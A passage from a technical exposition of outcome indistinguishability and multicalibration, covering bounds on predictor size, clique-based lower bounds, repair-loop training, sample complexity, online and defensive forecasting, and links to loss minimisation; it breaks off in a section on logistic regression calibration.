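Suppose the checkers have a million gates and the tolerance is 0.1. Ignoring the hidden constants, the first bound is $10^6/0.01 = 10^8$ gates, which a computer can easily handle. With ten queries, the second is $10^6 \times 10^{100} = 10^{106}$. The constant in that exponent matters a lot, and counting 33 corrections at a factor of 21 each lowers the bound to about $10^{50}$, which is still roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

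The bound in the first row stays the same when the checkers are shown the prediction, because the circuit already computes it and can pass it on. A judge who sees the predictions can therefore catch exaggeration that would otherwise go unnoticed, with almost no extra computation by the predictor.

Letting checkers see the predictor's code doesn't always require a much larger predictor either. If the part of a checker's size that depends on the code grows no faster than the square root of the code's length, the bound is only $O(s/\varepsilon^4)$, or about $10^{10}$ gates in the example. The bounds become large when checkers are big enough to run the predictor many times or to analyse its code at length.

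Tightening the tolerance also raises the bound on the predictor's size much more at the higher access levels. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the first bound four times larger but multiplies the exponent in the second by four. The multicalibration example with groups as small as 5% of the population needed a tolerance of 0.00005. At that tolerance, the first bound for a million-gate checker is $4 \times 10^{14}$ gates, and the second is too large to be useful.

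None of these bounds depends on how complex the true probability $p^*$ is. The argument uses $p^*$ only through the squared loss, which starts at 0.25 whatever $p^*$ is. If computing $p^*$ takes $10^{30}$ gates, a predictor with about $10^8$ gates can still pass every million-gate checker that sees its predictions, because it does not have to be close to $p^*$. The bounds guarantee only that such a predictor exists, and finding one may require a very long search through the class of checkers.

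### How cheap checkers can force an expensive predictor

Dwork and colleagues show that large predictors are sometimes unavoidable under query access, if a widely believed conjecture about counting is true. In that case, the bound is not due solely to a wasteful construction.

In a network of people, a $k$-clique is a set of $k$ people who all know one another. Counting the $k$-cliques among $n$ people by trying every set of $k$ takes roughly $n^k$ steps. Faster methods exist, but researchers believe the exponent must grow in proportion to $k$. Specifically, they assume that for some constant $\alpha > 0$, no randomised algorithm counts $k$-cliques in time significantly below $n^{\alpha k}$.

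The argument uses two facts about cliques. First, counts of smaller cliques give counts of larger ones. Counting the $(k-1)$-cliques among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by $k$ gives the number of $k$-cliques, because the sum includes every $k$-clique once for each of its members. Among four people who all know one another, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs, so there are $4 \times 3 / 3 = 4$ triangles. Second, Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum showed that the count for any network can be recovered from the counts for a few random networks. A source that gives correct counts for most random networks can therefore be used to find the count for any network.

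Suppose every case consists of a random network and a level between 1 and $m$. Level 1 concerns the number of triangles in the network, level 2 the number of 4-cliques, and so on. Each case also specifies some binary digits of that count, and the outcome is "yes" if an odd number of them are 1, so every outcome is fixed in advance. The levels are equally common, and the tolerance is $1/(100m)$.

1. The first checker deals only with level 1. It counts the triangles itself and accepts if the outcome is right. It accepts every real outcome at this level, so outcomes drawn from the predictions must also be right in at least 99% of level-1 cases. It follows that rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 gives the right answer in at least 98% of them.
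2. The second checker deals with level 2. It breaks the count of 4-cliques into triangle counts and gets those by querying the predictor. The predictor could be wrong about exactly these networks, so the checker queries it about random networks instead, works back to the counts it needs, and repeats this to make errors rare. It now knows the right outcome with 99% probability and accepts only that outcome, so the predictor must be right about most level-2 cases too.
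3. The third checker uses the predictor's level-2 answers to check level 3, and the process continues up to level $m$. At each level, rounding gives the right answer in at least 94% of cases. That is accurate enough for the next checker, so the errors do not accumulate.

A predictor that withstands all $m$ checkers can therefore count the largest cliques on most random networks, and with a little extra work on any network. By the assumption, this takes the predictor about $d^{\alpha m}$ steps on networks of $d$ people, while each checker takes about $d^3$ steps and makes about $d$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, then with 1,000 people and 30 levels each checker would take about $10^9$ steps and the predictor about $10^{45}$.

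The exponent grows as $1/\varepsilon$ in this lower bound and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the construction, so a better construction may exist. But no construction can keep the predictor's computation within a fixed power of the checkers' size and $1/\varepsilon$, as is possible when checkers see only the predictions.

Dwork and colleagues call this aspect of their results potentially disturbing, because some worlds cannot be modelled simply even if all we want is to pass simple tests. But it helps a weak judge. In this world, the judge could never count the largest cliques, yet any predictor that passes the judge's tests must count them correctly in most cases. The judge can enforce this because the predictor's answers to hard questions have to agree with its answers to easier ones, and the judge can solve the easiest questions unaided.

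Queries don't help when a problem lacks this structure. With squares modulo $N$, every query to the constant predictor returns 1/2, and the judge has no easier level to work up from.

The clique result is relevant to audits of the programs that courts in the United States often use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Outside auditors may receive only a file of past predictions. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at least be allowed to query the program, since they could then run much stronger tests with the same computing power.

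They also prove a version under the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger, but nobody has proved it. If it is, there is a world and a polynomial number of polynomial-time checkers with query access such that no polynomial-time predictor passes them all. The proof uses a similar ladder, built from a PSPACE problem that Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan devised.

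The second world needs only the weaker assumption, but generating its cases and outcomes may take exponential time, so it is less like anything a judge would meet. The result also holds only for a tolerance that shrinks as the cases get longer. In the clique world, cases and outcomes can be generated efficiently for any fixed number of levels, and the tolerance stays constant.

### Can a predictor withstand checkers larger than itself?

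In all the constructions so far, the predictor is larger than the checkers. This goes back to a 2009 theorem of Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, published eleven years before outcome indistinguishability was defined. For any function, however complex, and any checker size $s$, there is a circuit of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ such that no checker of size $s$ can distinguish the circuit's outputs from the function's with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. That circuit is a predictor that satisfies what is now called OI without access.

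The result is called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) traces the name to an analogy with graph theory, where regularity lemmas show that every graph is in some sense indistinguishable from a simple one. The best known, Endre Szemerédi's, shows that any large, dense graph can be divided into a few parts so that the edges between them look random.

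Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* that no small predictor can pass the tests of all polynomial-sized checkers. Prediction thus differs from cryptography, where a pseudorandom generator, a program with a fixed polynomial running time, produces output that passes every polynomial-time test for randomness, including tests that run far longer than the generator.

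A predictor limited to $s'$ gates may be unable to pass a larger checker. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan showed that some functions take only slightly more than $n s'$ gates to compute, where $n$ is the number of input bits, yet no circuit of size $s'$ can approximate them even moderately well. If the truth is such a function, a checker just large enough to compute it can accept exactly the correct outcomes, and no predictor of size $s'$ will pass.

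Dwork and Tankala (2025) noticed in *Supersimulators* that the truth in this argument is chosen after the predictor's size, and they reversed the order. Once the truth, an exponent $k$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are fixed, there is some size $s$, depending on the truth, for which some predictor with at most $s$ gates withstands every checker with up to $s^k$ gates. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, if a thousand happened to be a size that works, some predictor with at most a thousand gates would withstand every checker with up to $10^{300}$ gates.

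Some size must work because accuracy cannot keep improving by large steps. Take the predictor with the lowest squared loss at each of the sizes $n$, $n^k$, $n^{k^2}$ and so on. Suppose that a checker no larger than the next size has an advantage above 0.1 against one of these predictors. Correcting the predictor with that checker gives a new predictor of roughly the next size, with a squared loss at least 0.0075 lower. The loss cannot fall below zero, so this can happen at most 33 times. At one of the first 34 sizes, therefore, no such checker exists.

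This also explains why the obstacle disappears when the predictor is large enough to compute the truth. If that computation takes a billion gates, every predictor with a hundred million gates may fail, but a predictor with a billion can output the truth exactly and pass the tests of checkers of any size.

The result was already implicit in the construction for code access, because a checker that reads all of a predictor's code has to be larger than the predictor. Dwork and Tankala credit that construction, and their 2025 paper *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, which supersedes the first, also cites a related 2018 result on cryptographic key agreement. The conclusion holds even when checkers have no access to the predictor, because a checker with $s^{100}$ gates has room for many copies of an $s$-gate predictor and can simulate any queries to it.

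Giving the judge far more computing power than the predictor doesn't guarantee that the judge will detect the predictor's errors. Suppose that no polynomial-size circuit comes close to computing the truth, even on average. Some polynomial-size predictor still withstands checkers polynomially larger than itself, and it must be substantially wrong, because no predictor of that size can be close to the truth.

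We can learn little about any particular system from the theorem. The working size can be as large as $n^{10^{300}}$, which is polynomial but far too large for any physical system. The theorem gives no method for finding the size or the predictor, and it allows an advantage of 0.1, which is large enough to hide serious errors in small groups. It rules out a general guarantee but does not establish how often powerful judges would succeed against predictors of realistic size.

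### Features that nobody recorded

More computing power also can't make up for missing information. Suppose a bank's records describe loan applicants in detail but leave out whether their employer is about to close. In a group of applicants with similar records, half have secure jobs and repay with probability 0.9, while the other half are about to lose their jobs and repay with probability 0.3. If nothing in the records is related to this difference, the true probability given the record is 0.6 for everyone in the group. A predictor that assigns them 0.6 is exactly right under the definition, and it passes checkers of every size at every access level.

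A clerk could do better by phoning employers. Once the bank records the state of each employer, a checker can accept when the job is secure and the applicant repays. Within the group, it accepts real outcomes with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and outcomes drawn from the old predictions with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, an advantage of 0.15. The applicants are the same, but adding to the record has changed $p^*$.

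Dwork and colleagues point out that such information may be easy for a person to obtain even when no computation on the existing record could supply it. So the choice of features can matter more to a judge than circuit size. Doubling the size of the checkers would not reveal the error of 0.3 in each of the bank's predictions, but one phone call per applicant would.

The checkers should not, however, use features that the predictor never receives. If only the judge knows which employers are about to close, the predictor has to give the same answer for both halves of the group. Any number it gives will be off by at least 0.3 for one half, and training cannot fix that. The judge could fairly say that the predictor lacks important information, but not that it misreports what its inputs show.

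When new features become available, Dwork and colleagues propose correcting the old predictions rather than starting again. They would collect new data that include the added features and let both the predictor and an enlarged class of checkers use them. The old checkers remain in the class, so the predictor cannot pass by giving up accuracy it already had.

The process can't go on forever, because one limit on the number of corrections covers all the stages together. Every correction lowers the squared loss by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$, whether it uses an old feature or a new one. At a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor that starts at 1/2 needs at most 33 corrections in total, even if the bank adds new features every year. This assumes that the applicants and their chances of repaying stay the same while the records improve. If a recession changes how many people repay, the loss can rise again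 and the count starts over.

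## Training by finding and repairing errors

The proof that a small passing predictor exists works by correcting a predictor step by step, and the same steps also work as a training algorithm. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave this algorithm for multiaccuracy and multicalibration in 2017, and Dwork and colleagues extended it to checkers at every access level.

### The repair loop

Write $D(x)$ for $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$, so that a checker's advantage is the absolute value of $\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x) - p(x))\,D(x)]$. The loop runs as follows:

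1. Start with $p(x) = 1/2$ for every case.
2. Search the class for a checker with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If there is none, stop.
3. If the checker accepts real outcomes less often than coin tosses, swap its "accept" and "reject", so that $\mathbb{E}[(p^* - p)\,D] > \varepsilon$.
4. Replace $p(x)$ with $p(x) + \varepsilon D(x)$, and clip any result below 0 or above 1 back to the range.
5. Return to step 2.

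Predictions rise where the checker favours "yes" and fall where it favours "no". Some of them may move away from the truth, but the average squared distance to $p^*$ always shrinks. Before clipping, it falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - p^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(p + \varepsilon D - p^*)^2\big] = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - p)\,D\big] - \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] > 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2.$$

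Clipping never increases the distance to $p^*$, because $p^*$ itself lies between 0 and 1. The loop starts from the constant 1/2, at a distance of at most 1/4, so it makes at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ repairs, or 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. (Steps half as long each lower the distance by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$, which gives the limit of 33 corrections at a tolerance of 0.1.) The trainer doesn't need to know $p^*$, which appears only in the proof.

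The loop can also start from an existing predictor, such as a neural network that a hospital already uses. That predictor might be confidently wrong everywhere, at a distance of 1, so the limit becomes $1/\varepsilon^2$ repairs, or 400 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that such repairs barely reduce accuracy, and that any large change they make to the predictions is an improvement.

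The example with two visible bits, where the true probability is 0.9 when $a = b$ and 0.1 otherwise, takes two repairs. The constant prediction 1/2 is off by 0.4 everywhere, a squared distance of 0.16. The checker that accepts "yes" when $a = b$ has an advantage of 0.20. Since this checker singles out a group, the trainer can follow Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and shift the group's predictions by their whole average error instead of by $\varepsilon$. This lowers the squared distance by the group's share of the population times the square of the error, here $0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$. A second repair, for the cases where the bits differ, removes the remaining 0.08.

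| | prediction if $a = b$ | prediction if $a \ne b$ | squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| after one repair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| after two repairs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first repair also raises the average prediction over the whole population from 0.5, which was correct, to 0.7. Repairs can break requirements that the predictor used to satisfy, so the same group may need repair several times. The loop still ends because every repair reduces the distance to $p^*$.

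With fixed steps of 0.05, the same two checkers trigger twelve repairs, and the loop stops at predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. Each checker's advantage is then exactly 0.05, which is within the tolerance.

Multicalibration can take far more repairs than multiaccuracy, because the loop must also repair small slices of cases that share a group and a prediction. With a tolerance of 0.1, ten grid values and groups that contain at least 5% of the population, the proofs by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow about 11,000 repairs for multiaccuracy and 3.2 million for multicalibration. These are worst-case limits, but a slice with 0.05% of the cases does contribute very little to the total distance.

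### Why the trainer cannot simply reuse the records

A trainer has to estimate advantages from records, and chance alone makes the predictions for some groups look wrong. If the groups are fixed in advance, standard statistical methods can bound how large these chance errors are likely to be. But in multicalibration the slices depend on the current predictions, and so on earlier repairs that were influenced by chance patterns in the same records. The usual bound no longer applies, and the loop may start to repair errors that exist only in the sample.

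Using fresh records for every repair would solve this but take far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put a filter between the loop and the data. The loop submits its current average prediction for a slice. If that number is close to the average outcome, the filter reports only that it is close enough. Otherwise it returns the average outcome plus random noise. Most replies therefore reveal almost nothing about individual records, and results from differential privacy, the theory of extracting statistics without exposing individuals, guarantee that conclusions drawn this way carry over to new cases. With the tolerance and group sizes above, their formulas imply that the filter cuts the number of records needed by a factor of about 1,400 compared with using fresh records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

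### The search is the hard step

The proof that the loop ends does not bound the time each search takes. Suppose every case has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, and the groups are all combinations of four attribute values, such as smokers with high blood pressure who live alone and do not have diabetes. There are more than 600 billion groups, and a single repair may require checking all of them.

A faster method would have to learn where the errors are. The trainer can label each record with its residual $y - p(x)$, which is positive if the outcome was "yes" and negative if it was "no", and is larger in magnitude the more surprising the outcome was. A checker has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ exactly when its $D(x)$ correlates with these labels by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. So the trainer needs a method that takes arbitrarily labelled data and finds a correlated rule whenever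 the class contains one.

Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the class, and "weak" means that the learner may return a rule much worse than the best one, as long as it beats chance by some minimum amount. The returned rule may even lie outside the class, since any real correlation yields a valid repair. A weak learner only makes training longer. If the class contains a rule with correlation 0.05 but the learner guarantees only 0.01, each repair lowers the distance by at least $0.01^2$, and the maximum number of repairs rises from 100 to 2,500.

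Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient weak agnostic learner gives an efficient training algorithm, and that the converse holds. To see the converse, ignoring tolerances, suppose that some rule in the class guesses 60% of a set of labels correctly, and that we train a multicalibrated predictor with those labels as outcomes.

1. The rule must do equally well on coin tosses drawn from the predictions, or it would yield a checker that refutes the predictor. So it guesses 60% of the tosses.
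2. No guess about a biased coin beats naming its likelier side. So rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 guesses at least 60% of the tosses.
3. The predictor is calibrated, so rounding does as well on the real labels as on the tosses.

The rounded predictor is thus right at least 60% of the time, so anyone who can train multicalibrated predictors quickly can also solve the agnostic learning problem quickly. That problem is notoriously hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classes for which every training algorithm needs time that grows as some fixed power of the number of groups.

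Squares modulo $N$ show that a checker can exist even when a trainer knows no efficient way to find it. For a fixed $N$, if the class contains every circuit up to some generous size, one of those circuits has the two secret primes built in. It recognises squares, so it has an advantage of 0.5 against the constant prediction 1/2. Strictly speaking, then, the constant predictor fails for this class, and the claim that it passes every efficient checker is about checkers that don't have the primes and can't find them. A trainer without the primes also knows no efficient way to find the circuit, so the training loop would stop at 1/2.

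In practice, a trainer would fit a standard learner, perhaps decision trees or a neural network, to the residuals. This heuristic is not guaranteed to find a correlated rule when one exists. If it returns a checker, the trainer can measure the checker's advantage on fresh records, so the repair is sound however the checker was found. If it returns nothing, the predictor may have no detectable errors, or the heuristic may have missed them. The finished predictor withstands the checkers that the heuristic can find, but a judge with a better search method or a hint about where to look may still refute it. A developer who reports only that the loop stopped has therefore not shown that the predictor is outcome indistinguishable for the class they named.

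### How many records training needs

Those 600 billion groups increase computing time much more than they increase the amount of data needed. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough to train a predictor that withstands a finite class $\mathcal{A}$ of checkers, even if the checkers take its predictions as input. The natural logarithm of 600 billion is about 27, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formula gives roughly 11,000 records, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

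The formula is useless for an infinite class of checkers. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, show that when the checkers have no access to the predictor, the amount of data needed depends on the class's fat-shattering dimension. Roughly, this is the largest number of cases on which the checkers can produce every combination of clearly high and clearly low values. Because the amount of data needed depends on the checkers, a trainer who is short of data can concentrate on the errors that matter. In Hu and colleagues' example, the designers of a self-driving car might accept many mistakes about leaves on the road in exchange for very few about parked vehicles.

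Multicalibration needs more data under its usual measure of error. For each group, take every value $v$ that the predictor uses, compute how far the average outcome is from $v$ among the group's cases with that prediction, weight the result by their share of the population, and add up the absolute values. The error is the total for the worst group. Taking absolute values amounts to choosing a sign for each value $v$, and with about $1/\varepsilon$ grid values there are $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ combinations of signs. Each combination is in effect a separate checker. The logarithm of their number is about $1/\varepsilon$, so the formula becomes

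$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|\mathcal{C}|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups is at most a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that no method can do much better in general and converts earlier results to this common measure. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Task and method | Records grow as | At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
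|---|---|---|
| plain calibration | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| multicalibration, the 2017 repair loop | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | 1.3 billion |
| multicalibration, converted online algorithms of 2022 | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 160,000 |
| multicalibration, best possible | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8,000 |

Plain calibration needs few records because a constant prediction equal to the average outcome achieves it. Multicalibration over a fixed number of groups also needs few. Five groups divide the population into at most 32 cells, and the number of records needed to predict the average outcome in each cell grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The higher rate appears once the number of groups grows even slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

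The hard example in the proof has about $m = 1/\varepsilon$ kinds of case, ordered by increasing true probability. A small collection of groups is enough to approximate every split of this ordering into a lower and an upper part. In this example, a predictor with small multicalibration error must be close to the true probabilities, so a judge with a short list of well-chosen groups can enforce near-correctness. To meet this standard, the trainer must learn $m$ probabilities to within about $1/m$ each. Each takes about $m^2$ outcomes, so the trainer needs about $m^3$ in total.

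The methods that first reached $1/\varepsilon^3$ process the records one at a time, keep the prediction rule from every step, and answer each new case with one of those rules, picked at random. The same patient could get 30% today and 60% tomorrow. Noarov and Roth object that this randomness complicates auditing and fits badly with trustworthiness.

Fixing a predictor's random choices in advance doesn't always preserve its calibration. In one example, half the cases are of a kind that always turns out "no", and the other half are of a kind that always turns out "yes". For the first kind, a randomised predictor gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time. For the second kind, it does the opposite. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases that receive 1/3 turn out "yes", as do two-thirds of those that receive 2/3. But any fixed assignment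 of 1/3 or 2/3 to each kind has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

Their solution uses the fact that this happens only when particular cases recur often. They use the records to compute a confidence interval for the true probability of each recurring case, and they restrict the random predictions to values near that interval. Predictions for common cases are then nearly constant, and each rare case matters too little for its random prediction to do harm. They can then safely fix the random choices to get a deterministic predictor that achieves the optimal rate.

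These rates assume the trainer can go through every group in the class. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies the case where the trainer can reach the class only through a learner that returns the best-fitting rule for any weighted data. Let $d$ be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases its rules can label in every possible way. With unlimited computation, about $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ records suffice. With access only through the learner, about $d/\varepsilon^3$ suffice, and for a wide range of $d$ no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to the learner can do better. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 400$, that is 3.2 million records instead of about 170,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

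The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense. The bound on the number of calls is $d/\varepsilon^6$, or about 26 billion in this example. The bound also assumes a learner that always comes within a small, known distance of the best rule, which a heuristic is not guaranteed to do.

Okoroafor also finds classes for which training a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring the error of someone else's. A trainer can choose predictions that keep every error small, but measuring the error requires finding the worst combination of a rule and a sign for every predicted value. That search can be NP-hard even when finding the best-fitting rule is easy.

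### When outcomes arrive one at a time

Training from records assumes that future cases come from the same process as past ones, but a forecaster who makes a prediction every morning can't rely on that. In each round of the online setting, the forecaster sees a case, makes a prediction, and then learns the outcome. The outcomes can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who knows the forecaster's method, and there need not be any $p^*$. The forecaster only has to make predictions that the checker can't refute from the record of all $T$ rounds.

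A forecaster who uses a fixed rule cannot be calibrated here, because the adversary can answer "no" whenever the prediction is 1/2 or more and "yes" otherwise. Every prediction is then off by at least 1/2, too high in the first case and too low in the second. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that randomising the predictions solves the problem if the adversary cannot foresee the random choice.

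*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains why the total error grows as $T^{2/3}$. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the chance of "yes" in each round. Reporting that chance exactly could mean using a different value every time, so that chance errors never cancel. The forecaster therefore rounds to a grid of $m$ values. Over a million rounds with $m = 100$:

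- Rounding errors of up to 1/100 per round add up to at most about 10,000.
- Each value occurs about 10,000 times, and chance moves the number of "yes" outcomes by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ for each of the 100 values, which adds up to another 10,000.

The total error is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round. A finer grid would increase the chance errors, and a coarser one would increase the rounding errors. The best grid for $T$ rounds has about $T^{1/3}$ values. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some randomised method does as well without knowing the adversary's strategy. The same argument works for many groups at once.

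Researchers showed in 2025 that, for plain calibration, a forecaster can push the total error slightly below $T^{2/3}$ by choosing false predictions that make errors cancel. A judge who checks only calibration therefore gives the forecaster a small reason to be dishonest.

The 2026 result shows that three groups are enough to remove it. In its hard example, the predictor can see the chance of "yes" in each case. The first group contains the rounds in which the prediction is noticeably above that chance, the second those in which it is noticeably below, and the third the rest. Misreporting the chance causes errors that accumulate in one direction in the first two groups. Honest reporting causes only random errors in the third, but these add up to about $T^{2/3}$. No method can do better, and known algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors.

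These groups depend on the prediction as well as the case. If the groups depend only on the case and their number is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration method in each cell that the groups define, and misreporting is again an advantage. With about $(\log T)^3$ suitable groups, that advantage disappears, up to logarithmic factors.

An error of $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds is $T^{-1/3}$ per round, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ per round takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. Training from records has the same rate, so for multicalibration, facing an adversary does not increase the exponent.

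### Defensive forecasting

In 2005, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a simpler online method called defensive forecasting. The forecaster looks for a prediction that will not make its record worse, whichever outcome occurs, rather than estimating what will happen.

The method needs a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two rounds are in their cases and predictions. Before round $t$, the forecaster computes, for each possible prediction $p$, a sum of past errors weighted by similarity:

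$$S_t(p) = \sum_{\tau < t} k\big((x_t, p), (x_\tau, p_\tau)\big)\,(y_\tau - p_\tau).$$

A positive sum means that predictions in similar rounds have been too low. The forecaster then chooses as follows:

- If $S_t(p) = 0$ for some $p$, predict that $p$.
- If $S_t(p)$ is positive for every $p$, predict 1.
- If $S_t(p)$ is negative for every $p$, predict 0.

If $S_t$ changes sign without ever equalling zero, the forecaster randomises between two neighbouring predictions. In every case, $S_t(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$ is at most zero for both outcomes, apart from a negligible error when randomising.

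Let $Z_t$ be the largest total error after $t$ rounds on any test of unit size that can be built from the kernel. Then

$$Z_t^2 = Z_{t-1}^2 + 2\,S_t(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t) + k\big((x_t,p_t),(x_t,p_t)\big)\,(y_t - p_t)^2.$$

The middle term never increases the total, and the last term is at most 1 if the kernel is at most 1. So $Z_T \le \sqrt{T}$, and after 10,000 rounds the average error on every such test is at most 0.01.

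This rate is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound because multicalibration error sums the absolute errors at each predicted value, whereas defensive forecasting controls each test in a chosen class individually. The rate is also the best possible for such tests, since even when outcomes are drawn from the true probabilities, their total differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{T}$.

The predictions may be worth very little if the class of tests is small. Take a constant kernel, whose only test compares the total of all predictions with the total of all outcomes. $S_t$ is then the running total of past errors. The forecaster predicts 1 whenever it is positive and may predict 0 otherwise. That keeps the total between 0 and 1 for ever, so the test never finds a noticeable error, but the forecaster announces every day that rain is either certain or impossible. Catching this requires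 a kernel that takes the prediction into account. (Whether passing even strong tests shows any knowledge is a separate question, which matters for auditing.)

### From probabilities to whole distributions

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends defensive forecasting to outcomes such as the next word of a text or the rainfall in all fifty US states. In each round, the forecaster outputs a distribution over possible outcomes, and these distributions must satisfy outcome indistinguishability on average over all rounds.

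Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Fix the statistics of the outcome that the tests may use. For rainfall, these could be the amount in each state and the product of the amounts in each pair of states.
2. Use defensive forecasting to predict these statistics.
3. Construct a distribution that has exactly the predicted statistics, and output it.

The second step is harder than with yes-or-no outcomes because the prediction is now a list of numbers, and there may be no efficient way to find a single list that is safe against every outcome. But a randomised choice among several lists is enough, and a method from 2025 quickly computes one to high precision. The total error on each test still grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the test's size. The method covers infinite classes of tests without listing them, which earlier efficient methods could do only for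 yes-or-no outcomes.

For language, one of their examples uses a fixed neural network to convert the text so far into a list of numbers, and allows every test that is linear in those numbers. The guarantee holds no matter how the text is produced.

The bounds can be weak in practice. If we scale the weather data and the tests to size 1, the bound on the average error in a state's rainfall is $4\sqrt{3/T}$, which falls below 0.05 only after 19,200 days, or about 53 years. For groups defined by decision trees, the factor can be as large as $n^r$, where $n$ is the number of attributes and $r$ is the depth of the trees. With 100 attributes and depth 3, that is a million, and the bound on the average error falls below 1 only after about $10^{12}$ rounds.

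The guarantee also covers only the chosen statistics. In the rainfall example, the construction in the third step puts all the probability on at most 101 exact weather patterns. Their averages and correlations match the record over time, but a checker that compared the real weather with those patterns would almost never find an exact match. If the tests use only averages, the algorithm can output a single pattern with probability 1, and no test in the class will detect the false certainty.

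## Training by minimising a loss, and what rewarding a judge's approval does instead

Every step of the repair loop lowers the squared loss. Most machine learning also lowers a loss, but without looking for checkers. Ordinary training might still produce predictors that withstand checkers, because if some checker had a large advantage, there would be an easy way to reduce the loss, and thorough training should already have found it.

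### What an advantage is worth in loss

Take a predictor $p$ and a checker that may see the prediction, and let $D(x) = A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ as before. Write

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\,D(x)\big].$$

The checker's advantage is $|\beta|$, because the outcomes for each case average to $p^*(x)$. The repair loop's calculation, with a step of $\beta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, shows that changing every prediction from $p$ to $p + \beta D$ lowers the squared loss by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$. So if no such adjustment reduces the loss by more than $g$, no checker in the class has an advantage above $\sqrt{g}$. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) used this in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* to show when training doesn't need the repair loop.

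The converse is just as short. Let $h(x)$ be any change to the predictions that keeps them between 0 and 1. It reduces the loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,h\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^2\big] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,h\big].$$

The expectation on the right is at most the advantage of a checker that accepts "yes" with probability $h(x)$ where $h$ is positive and "no" with probability $-h(x)$ where $h$ is negative. If that checker belongs to the class and no checker in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the change can reduce the loss by at most $2\varepsilon$.

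*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers adjustments that depend only on the prediction and vary smoothly with it. It proves that a predictor is nearly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment can reduce its loss much. The corresponding checkers test calibration over the whole population. The algebra also covers adjustments that depend on the case, as long as the checkers match the adjustments.

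At an advantage of 0.05, the two bounds on the possible reduction in loss are 0.0025 and 0.1. Where the reduction falls between them depends on how concentrated the errors are. If every prediction is 0.05 too low, the checker that accepts every "yes" has an advantage of 0.05, and correcting the error lowers the loss by 0.0025. If the predictor gives 0 to a recognisable 5% of cases that always turn out "yes", and is right about the rest, the best checker has the same advantage, but correcting the error lowers the loss by 0.05. A developer who watches only the loss will easily notice a few large errors, but might dismiss an improvement of 0.0025 as noise.

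### When the best model of its kind still fails

Training can only adjust a model in ways that its model family allows. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a case's features and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The user guide for scikit-learn, a software library, claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because this loss is proper.

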